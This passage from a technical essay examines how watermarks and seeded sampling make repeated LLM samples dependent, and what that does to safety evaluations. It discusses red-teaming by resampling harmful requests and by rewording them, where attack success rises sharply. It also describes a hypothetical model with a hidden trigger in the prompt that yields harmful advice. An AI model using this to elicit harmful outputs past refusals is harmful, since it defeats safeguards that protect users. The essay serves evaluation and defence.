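A deployed watermark, though, may use one key for a long time, and under a single key the choice of token is no longer random. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated how far a fixed key moves the next-token distribution. They measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For the Gumbel-max and inverse-CDF rules, the average distance is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. In the three-token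 example, it is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

If an evaluator sends the same prompt twice, the model computes the same probabilities for the first token both times. The software also uses the same key and context to choose that token, so both responses begin the same way. The first token then becomes part of the context for the second, so the second token is also the same in both responses. The responses stay identical for as long as the key and the text alone determine each choice.

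A fix for a different problem eventually separates them. The problem arises because phrases sometimes recur within a response. Suppose the same four tokens appear twice, and each time the model gives two possible next tokens a probability of one half each. Ordinary sampling would make the same choice both times in half of all responses, but the watermark always does, because the same context gives the same values of ξ. This distorts even a single response and can trap the model in a loop.

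Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated-context masking. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used in the response. It uses the keyed numbers the first time a context appears and ordinary random numbers when that context repeats. Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their tests of TextSeal because contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat, but they later reported in their paper on TextSeal2 that repeats are frequent in code and long reasoning traces.

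vLLM's watermark also uses masking. Two responses to the same prompt therefore remain identical until a context first repeats within them, when each gets its own fresh random number. A short answer may end before that happens. Guo and colleagues asked for ten answers to each of 600 trivia questions and found that with vLLM's default watermark, 99.9% of requests returned ten identical answers, compared with 36% without a watermark. For school mathematics problems, where the responses are longer, the figure was 8%.

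Responses that have diverged can start to match again. The keyed numbers depend only on the last few tokens, so if two responses both contain "The final answer is", the sampler uses the same numbers to choose the next token in each, whatever came before. This assumes that neither response has already used the phrase. Guo and colleagues call such a shared phrase a template funnel. They prove that the Gumbel-max rule picks the same token in both responses with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. For d = 0.2, this lower bound is 67%.

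Funnels matter because they often come just before the token that decides the result, as when an evaluator asks for a verdict in a fixed format. Adding a few random characters to each prompt doesn't remove funnels, because the shared phrase is in the response. They can also link responses to different prompts, though token probabilities usually differ more between prompts than within one.

### Three levels of guarantee

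"Distortion-free" can therefore mean several things, and researchers use different names for them. Each property in the table holds on average over the possible keys.

| What the watermark leaves unchanged | Names |
|---|---|
| The distribution of the next token | Single-token or step-wise distortion-free |
| The distribution of one whole response | Single-sequence or weakly distortion-free |
| The joint distribution of K responses to one prompt | K-sample distortion-free, or strongly distortion-free if it holds for any number of responses |

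Repeated sampling needs the guarantee in the last row. The probability of any particular set of K responses must equal the product of their separate probabilities, as it would for independent samples. Guo and colleagues report that deployed watermarks guarantee this only for K = 1, where it is the same as the guarantee for one whole response. SynthID-Text's designers defined a form of masking that covers several responses, but they configured it to cover only one because masked tokens carry no watermark, which makes detection harder.

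Tests of quality won't show whether responses to a repeated prompt are closely related. Anthropic says the watermark does not affect quality, citing its own internal tests, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Gemini users, and a study in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers. In the ratings and the study, people judged responses one at a time, so the results would be the same either way.

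Anthropic compares its watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, starting from a randomly chosen digit. No player could tell the difference in a single game. But if a second game started from the same digit, it would have the same rolls.

### Key collisions

Wu and colleagues call the combination of the secret key and the context a "watermark key", and they call it a key collision when the software uses the same combination more than once. They argue that collisions are inevitable because the number of combinations is finite. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token contexts, but repeated sampling causes collisions long before the software has used them all, because it starts from the same context every time.

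A company could give each response its own secret key, but its detector would then have to try every key on each text. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts when it tries one key, it will wrongly flag about 63% when it tries 100. The company can make the detector stricter, but the detector will then miss more of the model's text.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free when keys collide, meaning that two responses use the same key. The three-token example shows why. Let X be the probability, under a given key, that a response begins with "Sure". To be distortion-free for a single token, the watermark needs X to average 0.1 over all keys. If two responses use the same key and each makes its own random choice, both begin with "Sure" with probability X². The average of X² over all keys is greater than the 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 expected from independent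 samples, unless X is 0.1 under every key.

Let X be the probability that a response begins with "Sure" under a given key. The average of X² exceeds the square of the average of X by the variance of X. The two are equal only if X is 0.1 under every key, but then the key doesn't affect the choice, and the choice gives a detector no evidence of the watermark. With the Gumbel-max watermark, X is 1 for one key in ten and 0 for the rest, so two responses that share a key both begin with "Sure" 10% of the time instead of 1%.

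The theorem applies only where keys collide. A system can avoid reusing a context across the responses to one prompt, though this weakens detection somewhat.

### Watermarks that add fresh randomness

People who press a "regenerate" button expect a new answer, so most recent watermarks choose each token partly with ordinary random numbers. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model at random, then uses keyed numbers to pick one through a knockout tournament. A repeated prompt can then produce different responses, but they aren't independent, because responses that reach the same context use the same keyed numbers. Responses from textGrain, which removes a set fraction of the randomness from each token, aren't independent either.

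TextSeal uses two secret keys. At each token, the software picks the second key with probability α, which can be anything up to one half, and otherwise picks the first. It then applies the Gumbel-max rule with the key it has picked. Two responses that reach the same context both use the first key with probability (1 − α)² and both use the second with probability α², so they share their random numbers with probability

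(1 − α)² + α²

This is never less than one half. vLLM also ships this method, with a default α of 0.1, for which the formula gives 82%.

In the three-token example, two independent responses begin with the same token 46% of the time. Guo and colleagues' analysis implies that two responses generated with the two keys do so 90% of the time at α = 0.1 and 73% at α = 0.5. The responses soon differ somewhere, because each token is another chance to use different keys. At α = 0.1, two responses use the same key for each of their first ten tokens only about 14% of the time. An evaluator who looked for exact duplicates would find few and might wrongly conclude that the samples were independent.

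Meta's researchers replaced this method in October 2026 with TextSeal2, mainly to make the watermark easier to detect. TextSeal's detector can't determine which key produced a given token, so it averages the scores for both keys, although only one carries any signal. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

TextSeal2 instead combines the keys before choosing the token. For each candidate token, the software converts the two keyed numbers into values from a normal distribution (a bell curve), adds them and divides by √2, which gives another normal value, G. It then draws a fresh normal value η (eta) and computes

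ρG + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ is a strength setting between 0 and 1. The result again has a normal distribution, so the software can convert it back to a uniform number and apply the Gumbel-max rule. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary sampling, and with ρ = 1 the keys determine every token. At equal diversity, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal.

With this change, repeated samples always share some of their randomness instead of occasionally sharing all of it. Two responses that reach the same context have the same G but different values of η, so their blended values have a correlation of ρ², which is 0.64 at ρ = 0.8. The correlation is zero only when ρ = 0, which would remove the watermark.

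### The routes compared

In the table, "harmless" means that the reuse doesn't create dependence between samples that an evaluator counts as independent.

| Route | What repeats | Usually harmless when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default seed of 0 | The whole pseudorandom stream, after each restart | All samples come from one run | An evaluator pools samples from several runs |
| The same seed in every request, including SGLang's default of 42 in deterministic mode | All the random numbers for a prompt | Each prompt gets one response | A prompt gets several responses |
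| Response cache, such as Inspect's | The stored text | Only the scoring has changed | An evaluator counts stored text as new samples |
| Greedy decoding | The most likely token at each step, apart from rounding errors | A grader needs one consistent verdict, or users also get greedy responses | An evaluator treats rounding errors as sampling |
| Gumbel-max watermark with one key | All the random numbers at a shared context | Each prompt gets one response | A prompt gets several responses, or responses share a phrase just before the deciding token |
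| SynthID-Text | The tournament's keyed numbers at a shared context, but not the candidates | As for the Gumbel-max watermark | As for the Gumbel-max watermark, but with weaker dependence |
| TextSeal | All the random numbers, at 50% or more of shared contexts | As for the Gumbel-max watermark | As for the Gumbel-max watermark, but with fewer exact copies |
| TextSeal2 | The keyed part of each random number at a shared context | As for the Gumbel-max watermark | As for the Gumbel-max watermark, to a degree that depends on ρ |

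## Which failure probability an evaluation measures

A model can have the same average failure rate with and without a watermark but still expose its users to different risks. Let f(x, r) equal 1 if the model's response to prompt x is a failure when the software uses random numbers r, and 0 otherwise. The prompt x includes everything the model reads, such as any system prompt and earlier conversation, and r includes all the random numbers used to generate one complete response.

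In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) writes a model's score on a test question in much the same way and assumes the random seed is independent of the question. Context-seeded sampling violates that assumption because it computes r from x.

### Three failure probabilities

The per-prompt failure rate, q(x), is the average of f(x, r) over fresh random numbers for one fixed prompt x. Anyone who sends x once to a system with ordinary sampling faces this risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also fixes the prompt and varies only the random numbers.

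The population rate, p, is the failure rate averaged over both prompts and random numbers, with each prompt weighted by how often people send it. If one prompt fails 2% of the time and makes up a tenth of the traffic, and no other prompt ever fails, p is 0.2%.

When the software computes the random numbers as a fixed function of the prompt, r = h(x), each prompt always produces the same outcome, f(x, h(x)). The failing share, s, is the share of prompts, weighted by traffic, whose outcome is a failure.

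Greedy decoding also produces a failing share, since it uses no random numbers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in very small models. They built prompts from random tokens, such as "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation, and asked how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular target. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true frequencies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same setting, so its one-in-a-billion failure is one prompt in a billion that fails every time.

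The share of prompts that cause a failure also depends heavily on which prompts the evaluation includes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They generated the prompts with the help of a second model, and changing that model changed the estimated probabilities. They warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

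### Why the averages agree

Suppose a company picks a secret key K at random, without regard to the prompts, and computes r with a pseudorandom function h_K. For any one prompt, a random key gives random numbers that are as good as fresh ones, so the average of f(x, h_K(x)) over keys is q(x). Averaging over prompts as well gives the population rate:

average of s over keys = average of f(x, h_K(x)) over keys and prompts = average of q(x) over prompts = p

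The result can fail if nobody chose the function at random. Complexity theorists encountered this problem when they tried to remove randomness from algorithms. In *Derandomization that is rarely wrong from short advice*, Goldreich and Wigderson study algorithms that generate their coin tosses from the input. These algorithms give wrong answers on only a few inputs, but they are wrong on those inputs every time, so running them again doesn't help. Shaltiel's *Typically-correct derandomization* (2010) surveys this work. In his slides on *Typically-Correct Derandomization for Small Time and Space*, William Hoza warns that the simplest version, which uses the input directly as the coin tosses, might fail on every input because the coin tosses are correlated with the input.

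Greedy decoding has no key to average over either. In the earlier three-token example, where every response beginning with "Sure" is a failure, q(x) is 10% but greedy decoding never produces a failure.

### A million queries

Suppose a system receives one million queries, made up of 1,000 prompts sent 1,000 times each, and every prompt has a per-prompt failure rate of 0.0001. If each query uses fresh random numbers, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, and the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120.

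Now suppose that each prompt has one fixed outcome, and that the outcomes of different prompts are independent. Each prompt has a 0.0001 chance of being one that fails, so the expected number of failing prompts is 0.1. Each failing prompt would fail all 1,000 times, so the expected total is again 100 failures. But the total is 0 with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, and otherwise it is at least 1,000.

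Real software may not satisfy the assumption that prompts are independent. If every request uses the same seed, all prompts share one set of random numbers. A watermark that hashes only the last four tokens can have a similar effect on the first token of a response, because chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker. In the extreme case, all prompts fail on the same random numbers, and the system has either no failures or a million.

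| Random numbers | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for every query | 100 | 10 | about 4 × 10^−44 |
| One outcome for each prompt | 100 | 316 | 90.5% |
| One outcome shared by all prompts | 100 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The first two standard deviations follow from a formula that Wang uses to separate sources of noise. The variance of a single outcome has two parts. Data variance comes from differences between prompts, and prediction variance comes from different responses to the same prompt. When an evaluator measures a failure rate with several samples per prompt, the variance of the result is

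data variance / number of prompts + prediction variance / (number of prompts × samples per prompt)

The two parts add up to p(1 − p), about 0.0001, in both systems. With fresh sampling, all of it is prediction variance, which the evaluator can divide by a million. With one outcome per prompt, all of it is data variance, which the evaluator can divide only by 1,000, and extra samples of the same prompts don't reduce it.

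Wang found a milder version of this shift in a real test, CRUXEval, which asks models to reason about code. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from prediction variance at a temperature of 0.8 and from data variance at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

The two systems also harm different people. With fresh sampling, each prompt has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so around 95 of the 1,000 prompts fail, usually only once each. With fixed outcomes, most likely no prompt fails, but if one does, it fails for everyone who sends it. Which is worse depends on the harm. If the danger is that a weapon recipe gets out at all, the first leak may cause most of the damage, so a system with about a 90% chance of leaking nothing is much better than one that is sure to leak. If the failure is a wrong drug dose, every copy can hurt another patient. The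 expected harm is then equal, but the fixed system concentrates it in occasional large failures. However, a developer can reproduce such a failure from a single complaint.

Jones and colleagues define three measures of deployment risk, and the two systems have the same value for only one of them. The table shows the measures for the 1,000 prompts. For the fixed system, each prompt's failure probability is set to 0 or 1, because that is what users would experience once the company has chosen its key.

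| Measure | Fresh random numbers | One outcome per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: the highest failure probability of any prompt | 0.0001 | 0 with probability 0.905, otherwise 1 |
| Behavior frequency: the share of prompts that fail more often than some threshold, here half the time | 0 | 0 with probability 0.905, otherwise at least 0.001 |
| Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one failure if people send each prompt once | 9.5% | 9.5%, averaged over keys |

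The aggregate risks are the same because people send each prompt only once. If they send each prompt 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure rises to almost 100% when every response is sampled afresh, but stays at 9.5% when each prompt's outcome is fixed.

### Testing one way and deploying another

Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in a test come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. The software's sampling method also has to match between the two, or the evaluator has to allow for the difference. There are four combinations, and what an evaluator can conclude depends on whether the test repeated one prompt or covered many. The table assumes that different prompts don't share random numbers.

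| Test | Deployment | Many samples of one prompt | One sample from each of many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | Estimates the chance of failure each time somebody sends that prompt | Estimates the population rate |
| Fresh | Context-seeded | Estimates the chance that the prompt will fail every time once the company has picked a key | Estimates the expected number of failures, but not how unevenly they will fall |
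| Context-seeded | Fresh | Counts as a single sample | Estimates the population rate |
| Context-seeded | Context-seeded | With the same key, shows what users of that prompt will get. With a new key, counts as a single sample | With the same key, estimates the failing share. With a new key, estimates its average over keys |

A safety team could easily test a model with fresh randomness before another team adds a context-seeded watermark for deployment. The safety team's estimate of the expected number of failures would still be right, but the usual formulas for the spread would be wrong. If the team measured q(x) = 0.0001 for a very popular prompt, that prompt would probably never fail in deployment but would have a one in 10,000 chance of always failing. The team might instead plan for a low, steady rate of failures.

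The reverse combination, testing in a deterministic mode and deploying with ordinary sampling, is more dangerous. An evaluator might turn on the deterministic mode to make a test reproducible, collect 3,000 refusals to one harmful prompt, and approve the model, even though those refusals provide no more evidence than one. Testing 3,000 different prompts with one response each would avoid this problem, even in the same mode, if each prompt got its own seed. But the evaluator still couldn't estimate the failure rate of any particular prompt, and so couldn't predict what a persistent attacker would achieve by repeating one.

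When the test and the deployment use the same key, context-seeding helps the evaluator, because one response shows exactly what every user who sends that prompt will get. This holds only while the model, its settings and everything it reads stay the same. A system prompt that includes the date could change the outcome from one day to the next, and rewording a request can also change its failure rate.

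Most deployed watermarks fall between fresh and fixed, because they mix in new random numbers or stop using the key when a context repeats. A prompt's outcome still varies, but less than it would with independent samples, so the right conclusion lies between those given in the rows of the table.

An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can compute the probability of a specific answer without drawing any samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote down a harmful answer and computed the model's probability of producing it. Seeds and watermarks do not affect the result, provided that the probabilities come from before the watermarking step. However, Angell and colleagues point out that a hand-written answer is only a stand-in for all the harmful answers the model might give.

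### When the model's choice depends on the prompt

Even when every sample uses fresh random numbers, whether a model fails can depend only on the prompt. For example, a customer-service model might add up the character codes in the customer's reference number and give harmful advice whenever the total is a multiple of ten. Computers store "k", "7" and "Q" as 107, 55 and 81, so the reference k7Q adds up to 243 and the model behaves well. The reference k7X adds up to 250, so the model misbehaves. Across customers the failures would look random, at a rate of about one in ten, but any one customer would get harmful advice either every time or never.

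An evaluator who sampled the k7Q prompt 3,000 times would see no failures. The samples would be independent, and the evaluator would correctly conclude that this prompt's failure rate is zero. Neither new seeds nor a new watermark key would reveal the problem. To find it, the evaluator would have to change the reference number. Prompts with 3,000 different reference numbers would produce about 300 failures.

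The share of cases that fail in this way may differ between tests and deployment, because the rule is fixed in the model's weights and was not drawn at random. If every test prompt used the same placeholder reference, the model might pass the whole test but give harmful advice to a tenth of real customers.

The example is invented, but models can learn to base their choices on meaningless text. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a random string in front of each example. In one task, the model had to produce new triangles from a network of connections it had memorised. Changing the string produced varied answers even with greedy decoding, where all of the variation came from x rather than r. In some cases this worked better than sampling at a higher temperature.

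Researchers who want varied responses now use this on purpose. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) distinguishes methods that always send the same prompt, and so depend entirely on sampling, from methods that give each output its own string. In *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model lists its options for each decision in a piece of writing, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. The responses stayed diverse under greedy decoding. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, its diversity score on open-ended chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because its picks clustered around the middle of the list.

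### String Seed of Thought

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tried to get models to make random choices without an outside generator. They prompted models to write a random string and then calculate a choice from it. The models mostly either added up the string's character codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options, or used a more elaborate version of this calculation that also depended on each character's position.

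Adding up the codes works well even if the model is bad at writing random strings. Suppose the model is choosing heads or tails, and each character's code is odd 60% of the time. If the characters are independent, the probability that the sum of n codes is odd differs from one half by 0.5 × 0.2^n. That is 0.1 for one character but only 0.00016 for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general bound. In practice, the best length in a test with nine options was about 24 characters. Longer strings gave worse results, which they attribute to arithmetic errors.

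Without the technique, GPT-4o chose tails in all 1,000 attempts when asked to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. DeepSeek-R1's choices were on average 4.3 percentage points away from the target with the technique, compared with 26 without it. An ordinary random number generator was 4.0 points away, since 100 draws rarely split exactly 30 to 70.

The source of the string matters to an evaluator. If the model writes a new string for each response, the string depends on r. Repeated samples of one prompt then produce different strings and different choices, and the share of failures among them estimates q(x) as usual. If the string is part of the prompt, it belongs to x, and the model will make the same choice every time unless it makes an arithmetic error or changes its method. Misaki and Akiba tested outside strings, using either one string for all the prompts or a new string for each.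 New strings also brought the choices closer to the target, though for uneven probabilities the model did better with strings it wrote itself.

When a model writes its own string, the variation between calls must still come from the sampler. Misaki and Akiba's procedure gives every call a distinct random seed. If the server reused the seed, the model would write the same string and make the same choice each time, though the choice would appear random. At temperature zero, Misaki and Akiba did get different strings, but only by adding the earlier strings to each new prompt and asking for another, which changes x.

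The strings can also vary without the choice varying much. The model QwQ-32B started 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 of the responses, it based its choice only on the first character. That character was a 7 in 45 of them, and the model chose tails in 43 of those 45. An evaluator who compared the full texts could have found every string different and still missed that those choices were nearly always the same.

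## Red-teaming by asking the same question again

A red-teamer may send a model the same harmful request a thousand times, get a thousand refusals, and conclude that the model is safe on that prompt. That conclusion holds only if the refusals are independent samples drawn with the settings users will get, the judge (human or automated) can recognise a failure, and users send the request in the same words.

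Even then, "safe" can only mean that the failure rate is low. If the model failed on the prompt 1% of the time, a thousand independent responses would all be refusals in only about one test in 23,000. If it failed 0.1% of the time, that would happen in 37% of tests. If all the responses shared their random numbers, the chance of a thousand refusals would be at least 99% at either rate.

### What one greedy answer misses

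Many evaluators send each request only once and use greedy decoding. This can miss most of the requests on which a model sometimes fails. The default is understandable, though, because Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding does better than sampling on most of the tasks they tried.

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and sent them unaltered to five models with downloadable weights. For each request, they collected one greedy response and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted those scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

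| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is 5 of the 313 requests. The model plainly refused a request about fake identity documents in one response, but in another it gave a legal warning and then started to comply.

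The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model fails fairly often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model A fails 5% of the time on 10 and never on the rest, while model B fails 0.1% of the time on 70 and never on the rest. With one response per request, A produces 0.5 failures on average and B produces 0.07. With 1,000 responses per request, A fails at least once on about 10 requests and B on about 44.

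Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. They liken comparing rates that estimate different quantities to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The success rate for one response and the success rate for the best of 10,000 responses are also different quantities.

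The two columns of Angell and colleagues' table differ in both the decoding method and the number of tries. A test by Chouldechova and colleagues on 100 harmful prompts helps to separate the two effects. As the temperature rose, the average success rate of a single response stayed mostly flat, except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. Near temperature zero, a prompt gets almost the same response every time, so its success rate is close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures, more prompts can have rates in between, and asking again helps on those prompts. If 10 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, ten tries at each will still succeed on only 10. If all 100 succeed 10% of the time, the average for one response is the same, but ten tries at each will succeed on about 65. So most of the increase in Angell and colleagues' table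 probably comes from the number of tries rather than the switch to sampling.

### Whether stronger models hide more

Joshi and colleagues, who oppose making deterministic inference the default, go further and argue that greedy testing becomes more misleading as models become more capable. For each prompt, they compare one greedy response with eight samples and count the attack as successful if any of the eight is harmful. The last column gives the difference between the two success rates as a share of the eight-sample rate.

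| Model | Greedy | Any of 8 samples | Difference | Share that greedy testing misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 58% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

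Taken at face value, the table supports the claim that greedy testing misses a larger share of the failures that remain in a safer model. It doesn't show that stronger models have more hidden risk. In the last five rows, the difference stays between 25 and 27 points while the eight-sample rate falls from 55% to 28%. The share in the last column rises only because the greedy rate falls proportionally faster.

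There are also reasons to doubt the table's numbers. Its caption refers to "our simulations", and Joshi and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used or name the judge. They also assume that every prompt with a harmful greedy response would produce a harmful response within eight samples. This need not be true, because a long greedy response can be very unlikely under ordinary sampling. I would read the table as an illustration of the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the per-prompt failure rate and k is the number of samples, and rely on Angell and colleagues for measurements.

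### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, drew far fewer samples per prompt but looked more closely at why the results varied. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt at every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

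Some of this variation does not come from sampling. At temperature zero, where the seed should have no effect, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label between runs, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to rounding errors. All five greedy responses were identical for 73% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Some of the label changes also depend on where one draws the line between refusing and complying. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts changed label when responses were sorted into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered this to 11.4%, and counting it as full compliance lowered it to 17.8%. For two of the models, Larsen also kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, which reduced the share from 26.8% to 17.5%. The least stable prompts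 were requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether complying does harm. Of those 112 prompts, 89% were unstable, meaning no label covered at least 16 of the 20 responses. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable.

The 20 settings may provide less information than 20 independent samples, because Larsen used the same five seeds at every temperature. If each seed restarted the generator, responses with the same seed used the same random numbers at every temperature.

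Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because a majority vote among three matches the majority of all 20 samples for 95% of prompts, compared with 92.4% for a single sample. This rule is sensible for estimating a model's usual behavior but isn't much use for red-teaming, which looks for occasional failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of samples, three samples would miss it 97% of the time, and a majority vote would discard it if it appeared only once.

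He also estimates that an attacker would typically need only two tries on prompts where the model ever complied fully. But the estimate includes only prompts that the model complied with at least once in 20 responses, so none could have an expected wait of more than 20 tries. With 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues can detect much rarer failures.

### Errors by the judge

Every extra sample gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 39.5% of the time. With 10,000 responses per prompt, an error rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of prompts on which the model never fails.

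They also tested this on a real model, Llama 2-7B. They sent it 50 harmful requests, without rewording them, and collected 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, with one response per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three of their judging methods.

| Judging method | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 0% | 100% |
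| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria for useful harmful content | 0% | 50% |

The keyword method counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text is incoherent, as some responses were. One author checked the responses by hand and found a success rate of about 42%, though Nguyen and colleagues call this an informal observation. At least half of the apparent successes under the keyword method were therefore probably errors. But the success rate under the strictest method still rose from 0% to 50%, so repeated sampling probably did uncover real failures too. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase is real.

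The 50% could be too high or too low, because nobody has validated the strict judge on these responses. The classifier's scoring model also picked the best response to each request. If the strict judge evaluated only that response, it could have missed harmful ones among the other 99.

The choice of judge matters just as much for comparing attacks. Of the eight attacks in the main benchmark, the one that ranked first when judged by keywords, with 96.0%, ranked last under the strict judge, with 2.7%.

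Errors of this kind seem unlikely to fully explain Angell and colleagues' results. Their judge found nothing harmful in 10,000 responses for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it made errors at the same rate on every harmless response, that rate could be at most about one in 50,000. Errors alone could then lead to a harmful verdict on at most 17.9% of requests for any model, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This isn't conclusive, because the judge may make more errors on some models' responses than on others'. Angell and colleagues also list the judge as a possible source of error.

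Nguyen and colleagues' settings include a fixed seed of 0, but the success rate rose, so the 100 requests can't all have restarted the random number generator from that seed. If the rate had stayed at 0%, readers couldn't have told whether the model always refuses or the software had returned the same refusal 100 times.

### Repeating a prompt under context-seeded sampling

Context-seeded sampling can return the same response each time a prompt is repeated. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. They wanted to draw several watermarked responses to a prompt and keep the safest and most helpful, but the standard Gumbel-max watermark gave identical responses as long as the prompt and the seed stayed the same. They had to add fresh randomness to the choice of each token.

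Verma and colleagues also measured safety with the standard version of this watermark. Qwen2-7B gave 3.9% more unsafe responses and refused 9.1% fewer harmless requests, while Phi-3-Mini refused many more harmless requests. These changes are surprising because the watermark should leave the failure rate unchanged on average over keys. Verma and colleagues suggest that restricting the randomness changes how each response develops.

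If the test used a single key, that key could also explain the higher refusal rate. A watermark that hashes only the last few tokens can give every response the same random numbers for its first token, so a key that happened to favour "I" over "Sure" would raise refusals across the whole test. Running the same prompts under many keys would show which explanation is right.

This test didn't measure what repeated red-teaming would find. Guo and colleagues did repeat their prompts in an earlier experiment, but they used trivia and mathematics. What follows is therefore inference from how the software works.

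Suppose that a model's failure rate is 1% on a prompt and on every rewording of it, and that an evaluator collects 1,000 responses.

| Test | Random numbers | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 1,000 times | Fresh | 99.996% |
| One wording, 1,000 times | Computed from the whole prompt | 1% |
| 1,000 wordings, once each | Computed from the whole prompt | 99.996% |
| 1,000 wordings, once each | Computed from the last four tokens | Depends on how far each rewording shifts the token probabilities |

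In the second row, the evaluator gets the same outcome 1,000 times. If Angell and colleagues had repeated their requests this way, the share of requests with at least one harmful response would have been about the same after 10,000 samples as after one.

Watermarks that mix in fresh randomness would not repeat every response exactly. But with vLLM's default watermark, repeated samples were identical for nearly all of Guo and colleagues' trivia questions and for far fewer of their mathematics problems, which had longer answers. I expect refusals, which are often short, to behave more like the trivia answers. An evaluator could then see varied responses to ordinary questions with long answers, conclude that sampling was working, and still collect copies of a single refusal to a harmful request.

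### Two effects of rewording

Under context-seeded sampling, rewording a prompt can change both the random numbers and the model's failure rate. An evaluator who rewords a refused request and gets a harmful response can't tell which change caused it. If each wording produces a harmful response 10% of the time and their random numbers are independent, then in 9% of pairs the model will refuse the original and respond harmfully to the rewording by chance.

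How much a reworded prompt acts like a new draw depends on what the software hashes. If it hashes the whole prompt, changing one comma gives every token new random numbers. If it hashes only the last four tokens, a change in the middle of the prompt doesn't change the random numbers for the first token of the response, so it affects that token only by shifting its probabilities. By Guo and colleagues' bound, a shift with a total variation distance of 0.02 leaves the first token the same in at least 96% of cases, averaged over keys. If the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses, 1,000 light rewordings could be equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws.

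Rewording a request can greatly change the failure rate itself. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the refusals. They then estimated each wording's failure rate with importance sampling, which measures rare failures with fewer samples. Rates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings with essentially the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording.

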